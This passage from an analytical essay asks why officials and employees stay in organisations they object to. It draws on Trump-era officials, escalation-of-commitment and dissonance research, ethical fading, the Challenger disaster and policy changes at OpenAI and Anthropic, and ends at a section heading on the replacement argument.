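Taylor's retraction is compatible with his having helped to stop some bad decisions in 2018. His mistake was to think this could last. Trump could replace anyone who obstructed him, and Taylor gave him a reason to by announcing the obstruction in a newspaper. In an interview with Persuasion about Trump's second term, Taylor describes a systematic purge of civil servants, which he sees as revenge on a "deep state" that Trump believes held him back in his first term. Trump had no wish to flatter these officials, so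 his belief is some evidence that they did restrain him, but it is weak evidence because a president can also find it convenient to blame his staff for what he failed to do.

Other officials have made the same defence about particular orders. The best-documented case is in the special counsel Robert Mueller's 2019 report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Mueller found that in June 2017 Trump told the White House counsel, Don McGahn, to have the special counsel removed, and that McGahn refused and was prepared to resign. Trump denied it. Mueller kept his job and finished the investigation. Mark Esper, a later defence secretary, wrote in *A Sacred Oath* (2022) that he had resisted ideas such as firing missiles at drug laboratories in Mexico. His claim is harder to assess, since presidents float ideas that they never pursue. McGahn refused an actual instruction and described it to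 federal investigators, to whom lying is a crime. Like the Justice Department officials who threatened to resign in 2004, he was prepared to leave over one specific decision.

James Comey, the FBI director whom Trump fired in 2017, was more interested in officials who never reach such a point. His essay in *The New York Times* of 1 May 2019 tried to explain the conduct of Attorney General William Barr and his deputy, Rod Rosenstein. In the passages HuffPost quotes, the process starts in meetings where Trump hardly stops talking. Nobody challenges his claims about what "everyone thinks", and he pulls everyone present into a "silent circle of assent". Comey admitted that he too had let such claims pass, at a private dinner with Trump in January 2017. Officials then move on to public displays of loyalty, which CNN (2019) took as a reference to a cabinet meeting where department heads praised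 Trump. They also keep quiet while he attacks institutions they value. By this stage, according to Comey, they believe that the country needs them to stay, and they have to look like part of the team to be allowed to. The Washington Examiner's *James Comey* quotes him as saying that they therefore use Trump's language and praise his leadership.

Comey describes something like the effectiveness trap, except that his officials also have to say things they don't believe, whereas Thomson's colleagues preserved their influence mainly by staying silent. But Comey was guessing at what other people thought, and the Washington Monthly doubted that Trump's influence explained Barr's behaviour. An official who had agreed with Trump all along would sound much the same in public as one who had gradually given in. Comey's example of a man with the character to avoid the damage was Mattis, who at that point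 was still not criticising Trump in public.

| Insider | Reason for staying | Promise | Result | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magruder | Ambition and loyalty to Nixon's team | None; he hoped for useful political intelligence | A cheaper plan, a burglary and seven months in prison | He could have objected or resigned |
| Short | To lead British relief and reconstruction work in Iraq | A UN lead on reconstruction and a push for a Palestinian state | A peace plan, but in her view only a minor role for the UN | In 2003, right to stay; in 2010, should have left sooner |
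| Taylor | To thwart Trump's worst impulses | None | Some restraint, by his account, which did not last | Wrong to think that officials could steer Trump |

Only Short had a promise that she could check, and she left within two months of relying on it.

### Who writes about having stayed?

Officials who are content with having stayed seldom write about it, because they have little to explain and few publishers would want the book. Magruder reportedly received a $100,000 advance, and according to Time, his publisher rushed the memoir out to take advantage of the publicity around his sentencing.

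Memoirs can exaggerate how often officials regret staying, because those with regrets may be more likely to write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 officials stay in jobs they have doubts about, and that 80 are later content with the decision and 20 regret it. If one in forty of the contented officials writes about it and two in five of the regretful ones do, there will be two contented accounts and eight regretful ones. Four fifths of the accounts would then express regret, though only a fifth of the officials feel it. Any gap of this kind makes memoirs unreliable for estimating how often staying is a mistake, though they are much better evidence of how people talked themselves into it.

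The public also tends not to hear about successful restraint. Mitchell rejected Liddy's first two plans, which included kidnappings. If he had also stopped the third, hardly anyone would have heard of any of them.

Regret can be useful to the person expressing it, too. When Magruder said he had lost his "ethical compass", he was speaking to the judge who was sentencing him. Egil Krogh, another Nixon aide who went to prison, gave better evidence of his regret by apologising in person to the psychiatrist whose office his team had burgled. The Christian Science Monitor's *Egil Krogh tells his story in "Integrity"* reports that Krogh also visited Nixon, who said he himself did not feel guilty.

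The selection of who writes memoirs may hide errors as well as successes. An insider who never realizes he deceived himself about his influence will not write a regretful memoir, and will probably say he is content with having stayed. So even a survey of every former official would show only how many regretted staying, which could be well below the number who should have left.

People who resign are selective in their memoirs too. Cook's *The Point of Departure* (2003) begins in 2001. According to a review in the London Review of Books, starting there let him tell a story of disillusionment without awkward questions about the compromises he had made earlier to stay loyal to Blair's project.

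## Why does time already served make it harder to leave?

An official who keeps putting off her protest can give the same reason after ten years as after one, but by then leaving also means admitting that the ten years may have achieved little. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course because one chose it and has already put time, effort or money into it. Economists call what can't be recovered a sunk cost, and hold that it should not affect what one does next.

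An insider's sunk costs are mostly non-financial. She has given the organisation years that she could have spent elsewhere, and has defended its compromises to friends who disapproved. If these costs keep her there, she will probably give a better-sounding reason, such as the good she can still do.

### Staw's experiment

The standard evidence is the organisational psychologist Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois each played a financial officer in a struggling company. The company could give $10 million to only one of its two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some students chose the division themselves, and others read that another officer had already chosen it. They then saw five years of results. Some saw that the funded division had recovered while the other declined, and others saw the reverse.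 They then divided a further $20 million between the divisions however they liked.

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 400 people recruited online. The table shows how many millions of the $20 million went, on average, to the division that had received the first $10 million.

| First choice | Staw | Dhanda and colleagues |
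|---|---|---|
| Participant's own, and it failed | 13.07 | 8.41 |
| Someone else's, and it failed | 9.43 | 6.99 |
| Participant's own, and it did well | 9.18 | 11.49 |
| Someone else's, and it did well | 8.35 | 9.02 |

Staw's students gave the most money to divisions that they had chosen themselves and that had then failed. Students who took over someone else's failing choice knew just as much about the division's needs but gave it $3.6 million less, so need alone doesn't explain the difference. Staw concluded that the students who had made the choice were trying to justify it.

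The replication confirmed only part of this. People again gave more to a division they had chosen themselves, by about 0.4 standard deviations. But they gave more to successful divisions than to failing ones, and people whose own choice had failed gave it only 42 per cent of the new money. They were moving money away from it, though perhaps less than people who had inherited the choice from someone else. That last comparison matters most for an insider, but it is the weakest part of the result, because Dhanda and colleagues do not report the $1.4 million gap between the two groups as significant.

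Other attempts to show this effect failed. Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) found no effect of personal responsibility among 365 Polish speakers. They had left out one step of Staw's procedure, in which students who made the first choice briefly justified it. The omission could matter if defending a choice is what ties people to it, and insiders defend their choices all the time. In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (1986), Singer and Singer put people in the position of having chosen a failing division and also saw no escalation. Dhanda and colleagues also tried a second scenario, about a bet on when a bus would arrive, and could not reproduce an earlier finding that personal responsibility made people persist.

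The wider literature looks more favourable to the idea that past investment makes people persist. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis that combined the results of more than 160 studies. It found that people persisted more when they had already spent more money or time, and when they were personally responsible for the original decision. They persisted less when they had information about what else they could do with the money. An insider who never finds out what other work is open to her lacks that kind of information. But the meta-analysis depends on the quality of the studies in it, and if journals preferred positive results, the average effect will be too large.

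It is also unclear how well findings about imaginary budgets apply to careers. Białek and his co-authors cite an experiment in which the same people honoured sunk costs in hypothetical scenarios and did the opposite in a task that measured their behaviour. A 2001 study by Dilip Soman found the effect weaker for time than for money, which matters here because time is most of what an insider has spent. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) chose that study for replication in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*.

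On this evidence, people probably do favour what they chose themselves, but only modestly, and they usually still take in bad news. This is a reason to be cautious about explaining a long career by escalation alone.

### Cognitive dissonance and its troubles

Staw's explanation is close to the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger set out in 1957 and Kunda drew on. In this theory, people who have acted against their own views can't undo what they did, so they ease their discomfort by changing their views to fit it.

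An insider who has worked for eight years on a programme she objects to has a conflict between her objection and her work. She can end it by resigning, by deciding that the programme isn't so bad, or by coming to believe that she is restraining it. The third is the easiest for her because she keeps both her objection and her job.

For decades, psychologists tested the theory mainly by getting people to argue for something they opposed and then measuring their opinions. Free choice became central to these experiments. A student who agrees to write an essay can't blame the experimenter for it, as she could if she were ordered to write it, so she should feel more dissonance and change her mind more.

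*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test so far, with 4,898 people recruited through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Two groups of students wrote arguments for an unpopular policy at their own university, usually a tuition increase. The experimenters reminded one group that they were free to refuse, and simply told the other to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the university to look into.

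Support for the policy afterwards, on a nine-point scale, averaged 2.60 among students reminded that they were free to refuse and 2.66 among those told to begin. The difference was tiny and in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts, although the first group did feel much freer to refuse. The experiment this one was modeled on had found an enormous effect, but it had only ten students in each group, and its result now looks unreliable because the sample was so small. A defender of the theory could reply that both groups had enough choice to feel dissonance, since even the students told to begin rated their freedom at 4.4 out of 9. That is possible, but the older experiments relied on the same contrast between high and low choice, and the belief that choice is essential came from them.

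Arguing for the policy did have an effect. Students who suggested other topics averaged 2.14, about a quarter of a standard deviation below those who had argued for the policy by choice. Those who argued against their own views also felt more conflicted while writing, as the theory predicts. But the ones who felt most uncomfortable liked the policy least afterward, which is hard to explain if discomfort drives the change. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out the simpler explanation that the students persuaded themselves by thinking up reasons.

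Under either explanation, an insider whose job includes answering critics risks persuading himself. Thomson's senior colleague spent three quarters of his time on such work, and he may well have come to find his own replies more convincing than he once had. It is hard to say how much more, because the students wrote for at most five minutes and still strongly opposed the policy afterwards. Nobody knows whether the effect would keep growing over years of similar writing or soon level off.

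The most famous story behind the theory has also come into doubt. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. In the book, when the flood didn't come, the committed believers kept their belief and tried harder to spread it.

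*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) disputes Festinger's account, drawing on his newly opened papers and magazines from the time. It reports that Martin's followers had been recruiting for months before the predicted date and that the group broke up soon after it. Martin also told the editor of a UFO magazine afterwards that she had not really expected the saucers to pick anyone up physically.

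The researchers had also interfered. Riecken had joined under cover, and Martin's followers revered him as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, Riecken told Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job over his beliefs, that he was losing his own faith, and asked for help. Laughead answered that he had "cut every bridge" and added, "I can't afford to doubt." His answer describes well what sunk costs feel like, but he gave it to comfort a friend who was only pretending to need comfort, so it is poor evidence of what he would have thought if left alone.

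Not everyone thinks this does much damage to the theory. The historian Aaron Gulyas, in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, pointed out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after the prophecy failed. Kelly agrees that they still believed in alien contact, and found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted. They seem to have given up the predicted date but not their belief in aliens, much as Vietnam's doubters could give up on one forecast of a peace conference and wait for the next.

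A commenter on the LessWrong post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* pointed out that, if Kelly is right, Festinger's team behaved much as their own theory predicts, by sticking to a failed prediction and winning converts to it. But Kelly argues that they knew their central claims were false, which would make their behavior deceit rather than self-deception.

People who argue against their own view move slightly towards the other side, and this finding from dissonance research has held up. The theory's explanation, that they shift because they acted freely and need to relieve their discomfort, is less well supported than textbooks used to suggest. Insiders can still talk themselves into things, but psychologists are less sure than they were about how this happens.

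### When long service is a good reason to stay

Someone who has spent twelve years in a ministry may stay because she can't bear to have wasted them, and also because the experience has made her good at her job. She knows which official drafts the minister's brief and which objections he takes seriously, and her colleagues have learned to trust her. That knowledge and trust can increase her future influence, and it would be foolish to give them up just because they took a long time to acquire.

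Calculating the net effect of staying shows the difference. Suppose the trade official now faces ten disputed licences every year, and the chance of refusal without her is still 0.06. Her presence raised this to 0.07 when she was new, and raises it to 0.10 after twelve years. Suppose the harm she adds and the credibility she lends total 0.2 a year. Her net effect was 10 × (0.07 − 0.06) − 0.2 = −0.1 in her first year, and is 10 × (0.10 − 0.06) − 0.2 = +0.2 after twelve. She now has good reason to stay, although she did slightly more harm than good at first.

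Her twelve years matter in this calculation only because they raised p, the chance of the better outcome with her present. If a new minister ignores her, p may fall back to 0.07 and her net effect to −0.1, even though she has still served twelve years. Staying because of those years would then be escalation of commitment.

Other people also reward persistence. Umphres (2020) reports four experiments and a replication in which 2,754 American adults judged decision makers who had either continued or stopped after an earlier investment. They rated those who continued as more competent, warm and confident. When there had been no earlier investment, the pattern reversed. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, found that people who escalate their commitment are both trusted and trustworthy. So an insider who sticks with a struggling project may gain some real influence. But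 her colleagues' admiration will also feel like a sign that the project is worth continuing, even though they would admire her persistence if the project were hopeless.

### The newcomer test

To separate escalation from a sensible use of experience, an insider can ask whether a newcomer would take the job today. This imagined newcomer has the insider's values, rank, skill, contacts and trust from colleagues, and knows just as much about what happened to past objections. But she had no part in the insider's past decisions, so she has no need to justify them.

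Staw's experiment has nearly the same structure. The Economics and Business Review article opens by asking the reader to imagine being a finance chief who backed a failing programme, and then one who has just taken over the job. The article also cites evidence that doctors continue failing treatments they would not be willing to start for another patient with identical symptoms. Like the new finance chief, a doctor deciding how to treat that other patient has no earlier decision of their own to stand by.

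The test gives different results for different officials who doubted the Vietnam War. A newcomer who shared the doubts of Thomson's senior colleague would very likely have refused a job that consisted mostly of defending the war. The result is less clear for George Ball. After July 1965 a newcomer would have known that the president had heard the full case against the war and rejected it. But Vietnam had taken up no more than a tenth of Ball's time that spring, so someone who opposed the war might well have taken his post for the rest of the work. That would have been a good reason to stay, but a different one from the restraint Ball said he provided.

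An insider's sunk costs don't all come out of the test in the same way:

- **Years.** These count only as far as they have produced skill, rank or trust, which the newcomer already has. Any reluctance to waste them drops out.
- **Friends.** The pleasure of working with them lies in the future, so it is a fair reason to want to stay. But it is a benefit to the insider, and she should not enter it as good done to the people her organisation harms.
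- **Identity.** An insider may have come to see herself as the conscience of her department. The newcomer doesn't need the job in order to know who she is, and this is probably the cost that insiders find hardest to set aside, because losing it would hurt whatever the merits of leaving.
- **Unvested shares.** An employee receives these only if she is still employed on a set date, so they are future pay and not a sunk cost at all. The newcomer should consider the job once with the shares and once without. If she would accept it only with them, money is keeping the insider there. (Whether people time their departures around such dates is a separate question.)
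- **Compromises already defended to others.** The newcomer knows what the organisation did but has never told anyone that it was justified. An insider who has done so many times has both a reputation for consistency to protect and, if the essay experiments are any guide, a somewhat inflated view of her own arguments.

The test leaves out the effects of quitting. An insider who leaves may abandon a case halfway through or break a promise to her staff, while a newcomer who declines the job disrupts nothing. If the newcomer would only narrowly decline, these harms may be enough to justify staying, at least until the case is over. Other effects favor leaving, since resigning and explaining why sometimes makes the news, while turning down a job rarely does.

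The years that colleagues have already put in may also make it harder for a newcomer to leave. Białek and his co-authors mention research by Christopher Olivola on people who persist with something because of what somebody else has put into it, for example by continuing to eat a bland cake because another person went to the trouble of making it. Someone who joins a team that has spent years on a failing effort could easily take on the team's commitment to it.

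The most serious problem with the test is that the insider has to imagine the newcomer, and can without noticing give her the same exaggerated idea of what the job achieves. The newcomer will then gladly accept. The test removes the pull of the past but doesn't correct the insider's estimate of her influence. The insider would do better to show her actual record to someone who has no stake in it, or even let them make the decision. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan found conditional support for this remedy in a working organisation.

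## How do personal limits shift without a decision to shift them?

An insider's objections to her work can weaken gradually over the years without her deciding that they should. This differs from escalation of commitment, which can leave her still knowing what she objects to. If her values have changed and she imagines a newcomer considering her job, she gives the newcomer her current values. The imagined newcomer may then see nothing wrong with work that would have shocked the insider in her first month.

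### Ethical fading

Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, named the process by which people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. According to Notre Dame News, they leave ethics out of the decision because they don't realise it has ethical implications. An official in this state thinks about the delivery schedule for an arms sale, so she doesn't consider whether the sale's harm is acceptable.

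Tenbrunsel and Messick treat fading as a form of self-deception, an "internal con game", and name four things that make it easier. All four could occur in the trade ministry. Euphemism lets the official approve "capability support" when the crates contain missiles. Because changes come in small steps, this year's list of buyers looks much like last year's. Errors about causes let her blame a massacre entirely on the army that carried it out. And because she sees the sale only from her own position, she can conscientiously check that the forms are complete, as her role requires, and feel that she has done nothing else.

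Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people disown what reflects badly on them. *Always the hero to ourselves* (Moore, 2016) discusses a study in which people had to say whether a voice they heard was their own. Their answers depended partly on whether they felt good or bad about themselves at the time. This is only weak evidence that people would disown their part in an arms sale, though.

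In an experiment described in Almendron's *Stumbling Into Bad Behavior*, participants who were told they would pay a modest fine for breaking an agreement cheated more than those who were told there was no penalty. The fine led them to treat the choice as a question of cost rather than ethics. Legal review could easily have the same effect on an insider. Once lawyers approve each shipment, she may stop asking whether the shipment is right and ask only whether they have signed.

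Fading also affects how people remember what they did. Notre Dame News reports Tenbrunsel's view that people expect to behave ethically, fail to, and then believe that they did. If so, asking an insider whether she has ever crossed one of her own limits is not much use, since she may sincerely say no. *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) later applied the idea to unintentional unethical behaviour. Fading can still count as self-deception if Mele is right that people can deceive themselves without intending to. But some fading may result only from habit and being busy, without any wish behind it.

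### Do people cheat more when temptation grows slowly?

Psychologists have tested small steps more directly than the other three items on Tenbrunsel and Messick's list. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* summarises 2015 work by David Welsh and three colleagues. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how people in that work solved puzzles over three rounds, each offering more money than the last. Lying about the results rose from round to round.

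Larger rewards alone could explain that, so the useful comparison is with people who faced a large temptation suddenly. Across four experiments, Welsh and colleagues found that gradual change led to more cheating. They attributed this to moral disengagement, Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off self-blame for harm they take part in. In a passage that PRSB quotes, they write that moral disengagement is likely "when unethical behavior develops gradually over time rather than abruptly". In one experiment, they prevented the cheating by first having people think about risk and bad outcomes.

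Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The brain adapts to dishonesty*, studied how repetition affects lying. Participants estimated how much money was in pictured jars partly filled with pennies. Wrong estimates earned money for the participant in some conditions and for an associate in others. Lies that benefited the liar grew larger during the task. When only the other person gained, people lied at a constant rate, RealKM (2016) reports.

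Among participants who did the task in a brain scanner, activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, fell as they kept telling self-serving lies, and a larger fall from one trial to another predicted a larger increase in lying on the next, according to *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*. Engelmann and Fehr (2016) note that time in the scanner alone can't explain the fall, and that getting used to the rewards can't either, because the payouts varied at random.

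Other researchers have found less evidence of such a rise. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Effron and others in which people had 20 chances to lie and received the winnings from all of them. Lying fell while many rounds remained and rose at the very end, when people saw their last chance. Garrett had paid for only one randomly chosen round, and Wu and colleagues suspected that this explained the difference. They had 76 students in China roll dice on a computer 20 times and write down the results, with higher numbers earning more money. Lying rose steadily among the 38 students paid for one random round, but it rose and then fell among the 38 paid for every round.

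The first of those results looks a little stronger than it is, because Wu and colleagues fitted the students' lying to a power curve that had to start at zero and so could only go up. But they also found, by a separate method, that lying changed differently over time in the two groups.

In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) tested both ways of paying with 46 people, who each reported 180 dice rolls, and found no significant rise in lying under either. In an earlier experiment with 40 people, the average report fell slightly, from 3.82 in the first half to 3.70 in the second, where honest reports would average 3.5. Participants were also memorising strings of letters, which seems to reduce lying, so these experiments are not a clean test of Garrett's finding, but they are a reason not to assume that lying always escalates steadily.

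Nils Köbis and colleagues got the opposite result to Welsh. Pacific Standard's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* describes their first experiment, in which 86 students played the heads of construction companies bidding for a project. Some could invite a public official to a banquet and only later offer a private holiday, while others could offer the holiday straight away. Across four experiments, people were more likely to give the large bribe when they could do so straight away. In the Association for Psychological Science's *When a "Golden Opportunity" to Bribe Arises, It's Hard to Pass Up*, Köbis calls this surprising and suggests that a single act can be attractive because it brings the larger benefits at once.

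Insiders don't often meet a golden opportunity of that kind. Their organisation asks for something slightly worse than last time, and they gain little from agreeing except avoiding a quarrel. They also agree alongside colleagues, which may matter, because *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty* reports that the share of participants who lied grew the longer they worked with a partner. Welsh's experiments are therefore probably the better model, but nobody has run them over a period as long as ten years. Most of these studies also measured how much people lied, whereas ethical fading is a claim about what people notice. A student who inflates her sixteenth dice roll knows that she is lying. Even the weaker brain response in Garrett's study suggests only that lying came to bother people less.

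### The Challenger launches

The best-known account of a limit shifting in a workplace is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, letting hot gas escape.

The engineers designed the joint assuming that hot gas would not damage the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it did. They investigated and calculated that a ring could survive considerably more erosion than they had seen, and the flights continued. Later flights came back with worse damage, including soot blown past the first ring and, in 1985, erosion of a backup ring. Each time, the engineers compared the new damage with what they had already accepted and found a reason to think some safety margin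 remained. Vaughan called this shift from a standard of no erosion to one of tolerable erosion the normalisation of deviance.

Vaughan did not think the people involved were breaking rules or knowingly gambling with lives. They held the required reviews and signed the required papers. That makes the case more worrying for a conscientious insider, who might assume she would notice if her standards had slipped badly.

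Vaughan's account fits the years before the accident better than the last night. By then some engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did not regard the damage as normal. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo the previous July that a failed joint could cost lives. On the eve of the launch he and his colleagues argued against flying in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice. This looks like ordinary pressure from an important customer. Vaughan argues that the earlier decisions still contributed heavily, because the engineers now had to prove that a joint with a long record of official approval was unsafe. Both explanations could be true, but Boisjoly's own limit had plainly not faded, and the managers who overruled him were using a different one.

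### Ten per cent at a time

Suppose the trade official will accept any annual increase of up to 10 per cent in arms sales to a certain country. Sales start at £100 million, and the ministry raises them by 10 per cent every year, so she accepts each increase. After eight years, sales have reached about £214 million (£100 million × 1.1⁸). If the ministry had proposed that figure in her first year, she might well have resigned.

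Now suppose that on her first day she had written down £100 million and resolved to refuse anything more than 10 per cent above it. She would accept £110 million in the first year and refuse £121 million in the second. Smaller steps would not get round this. If sales rose by 2 per cent at a time, she would refuse the fifth increase, because 1.02⁵ is 1.104, whereas an official who looks only at the previous year would go on agreeing indefinitely. (How well written red lines work in practice is a separate matter.)

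The written figure can also mislead her. If prices had doubled over the eight years, £214 million would buy only 7 per cent more weapons than £100 million did at the start, and she would be wrong to think her standards had collapsed. The country might also have been invaded, which could be a good reason for the increase. A fixed starting point shows her how far practice has moved, but she still has to work out whether it moved for a good reason.

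### Two changes at AI companies

In 2019 the AI company OpenAI, until then a non-profit, set up a for-profit arm called OpenAI LP. Miles Brundage, who worked there on policy, said at the time that the change had worried him because the non-profit status was part of what had attracted him. He had since "come around". He had looked into the details and found many steps meant to keep the organisation centred on its mission. He was also reassured that "so many others at the org had raised such concerns already", because he saw it as ultimately a matter of culture.

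Brundage noticed that his view had changed and explained why in public, so this is hardly a pure case of fading. His first reason has some merit, because anyone could examine the steps and argue about whether they were enough. The second is weaker, because a hundred worried colleagues can reassure each other while the plan goes ahead unchanged, much as Thomson felt better for being called a favourite dove. Their worry has some value if they would act on it later, but that depends on their staying. By the time Brundage left in 2024, many of them had gone, and OpenAI was reportedly planning to restructure as a for-profit public benefit corporation.

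The second change was to a written limit. In September 2023 Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it had to have ready for each level of dangerous capability in its models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the board approved the new policy unanimously.

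Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests had proved harder to interpret than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, since a RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Worry about rivals lay behind all of this. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

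Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. It also promised a roadmap of safety goals, which it would grade itself on but did not consider hard commitments. Chris Painter, director of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, liked the reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*.

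Part of the limit had already moved before 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Dropping the pause was a large change from the first version but a fairly modest one from the second. Williams and Freund say they were less troubled by the change partly because the commitment had always been conditional.

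Anthropic's board openly decided to change the policy, but the change may have moved some employees' personal limits without any decision of their own. A researcher who told herself in 2023 that she could work there because the company would stop at a certain point had, in effect, let the company set her red line. If she did nothing when the policy changed in February 2026, her limit moved with it. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that people had made career decisions based on the commitment to pause, and another said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them.

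### Telling drift from learning

Holden Karnofsky, who led the change and is married to Anthropic's president, calls it learning. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says he always expected the first version to need revision, and argues that people should judge each change on its merits, with no strong presumption for or against it. He has a point, since someone who never revises a limit can't use what she learns. But a person who is drifting would sincerely say the same thing.

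One way to tell them apart is to ask what new fact prompted the change, and whether that fact would have persuaded the person at the start. Brundage's discovery of safeguards in the new structure meets this standard. Anthropic's reasons meet it in part. The company does seem to have been surprised by how hard the tests were to interpret. But Karnofsky writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery, and that he already thought security against state hackers was unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon. Those facts may justify a weaker policy, but they don't explain very well why he supported a stronger one in 2023. He says he had expected companies to find such policies easier to revise.

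Revising a limit is also more suspect on the day it would make people stop than at a time when it doesn't yet restrict them. Anthropic revised its limits before its models reached the higher levels, which is in its favour, though its leaders thought the models might well get there within two years. Karnofsky also reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, because admitting otherwise would have required a pause or slowdown. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he takes the pressure as evidence that the rule was distorting its judgement of risk. A critic could answer that any limit creates such pressure when it is about to take effect, and that the remedy is to have someone else measure the capabilities. I doubt the episode alone could settle this, but one would expect the pressure he describes to produce motivated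 reasoning.

An insider can also check whether her revisions keep loosening her limits. Someone who is learning should sometimes find that a limit was too loose. If each honest revision were equally likely to tighten or loosen a limit, five in a row would loosen it only about 3 per cent of the time. Such a run is more likely if she started out unusually cautious, so it is a warning but doesn't prove that her limits are slipping. The Challenger engineers would have had that warning, since they kept raising the amount of damage they would accept.

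Finally, the new limit should still be able to stop something. "Fly as long as some margin remains" could hardly stop a flight, because the engineers recalculated the margin after each one. Anthropic has kept some firm commitments, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. For the rest it relies mostly on public disclosure, and Williams and Freund object that it will "effectively be grading its own homework", because outsiders review its risk reports only under narrow conditions. Anthropic does at least publish its old policies, so an employee can compare the latest one with the policy in force when she joined. It lists three further versions between April and May 2026, each with the changes marked.

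## Is "someone worse would do it" an excuse or a sound argument?

An insider can know exactly how far her limits have moved and still carry on, because she thinks someone else would do the work if she refused. This is the replacement argument, the claim that refusing changes nothing or makes things worse. A trade official can rely on it without believing that the minister listens to her, because she thinks her replacement would process the licences more carelessly.

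People who use the argument are sometimes uneasy about it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 and told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", as Neuron Makers quotes him. Though he called it an excuse, it was probably true to some extent, since other researchers were working on neural networks too.

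### Bandura's eight mechanisms

Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement lists eight ways people escape the self-blame that would normally stop them from doing wrong. *Why Employees Do Bad Things* (Moore, Detert and colleagues, 2012) applies them to the workplace, and some of the examples below come from that paper.

| Mechanism | Workplace example |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | A manager treats a colleague unfairly and calls it protecting the organisation |
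| Euphemistic labelling | Staff who go along with a fraud become "team players" |
| Advantageous comparison | A clerk pads her expenses slightly and thinks of the colleague who invents whole trips |
| Displacement of responsibility | An official approves a bad licence because the minister wanted it |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Twelve people initial a file, and none of them thinks of the decision as theirs |
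| Distortion of consequences | An employee steals from a large, profitable firm and calls it a victimless crime |
| Dehumanisation | A salesman refers to the pensioners he overcharges as sheep |
| Attribution of blame | A lender says that the families who lost their homes should have read the contract |

Moore and her co-authors wrote a short questionnaire to measure how readily people think in these ways. Across four studies, people who scored higher reported more unethical behaviour of their own, were more likely to choose fraud in a test, and made a more self-serving decision at work. Their supervisors and colleagues also reported more misconduct by them, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on people's honesty about themselves. The scores predicted all this better than older measures such as empathy or Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others ruthlessly. But Moore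 and colleagues note that such traits generally have small effects, so a measure doesn't have to predict very much to outdo them.

*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences* (Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) combined the research on moral disengagement at work. In this research, euphemistic labelling had a stronger link with misconduct than either moral justification or diffusion of responsibility. Ogunfowora and colleagues suggest that the most important mechanism may depend on the setting, with diffusion of responsibility mattering more in teams.

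The replacement argument can draw on several of Bandura's eight mechanisms, though it isn't one of them. "It would happen anyway" plays down the consequences, and "the others are worse" is an advantageous comparison. But Bandura's list describes how people come to feel blameless, and they may be right. If the official's successor really would approve more missiles, her comparison with him is accurate. Someone who classifies her argument as moral disengagement still has to find out whether it is true.

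### Glover and his critics

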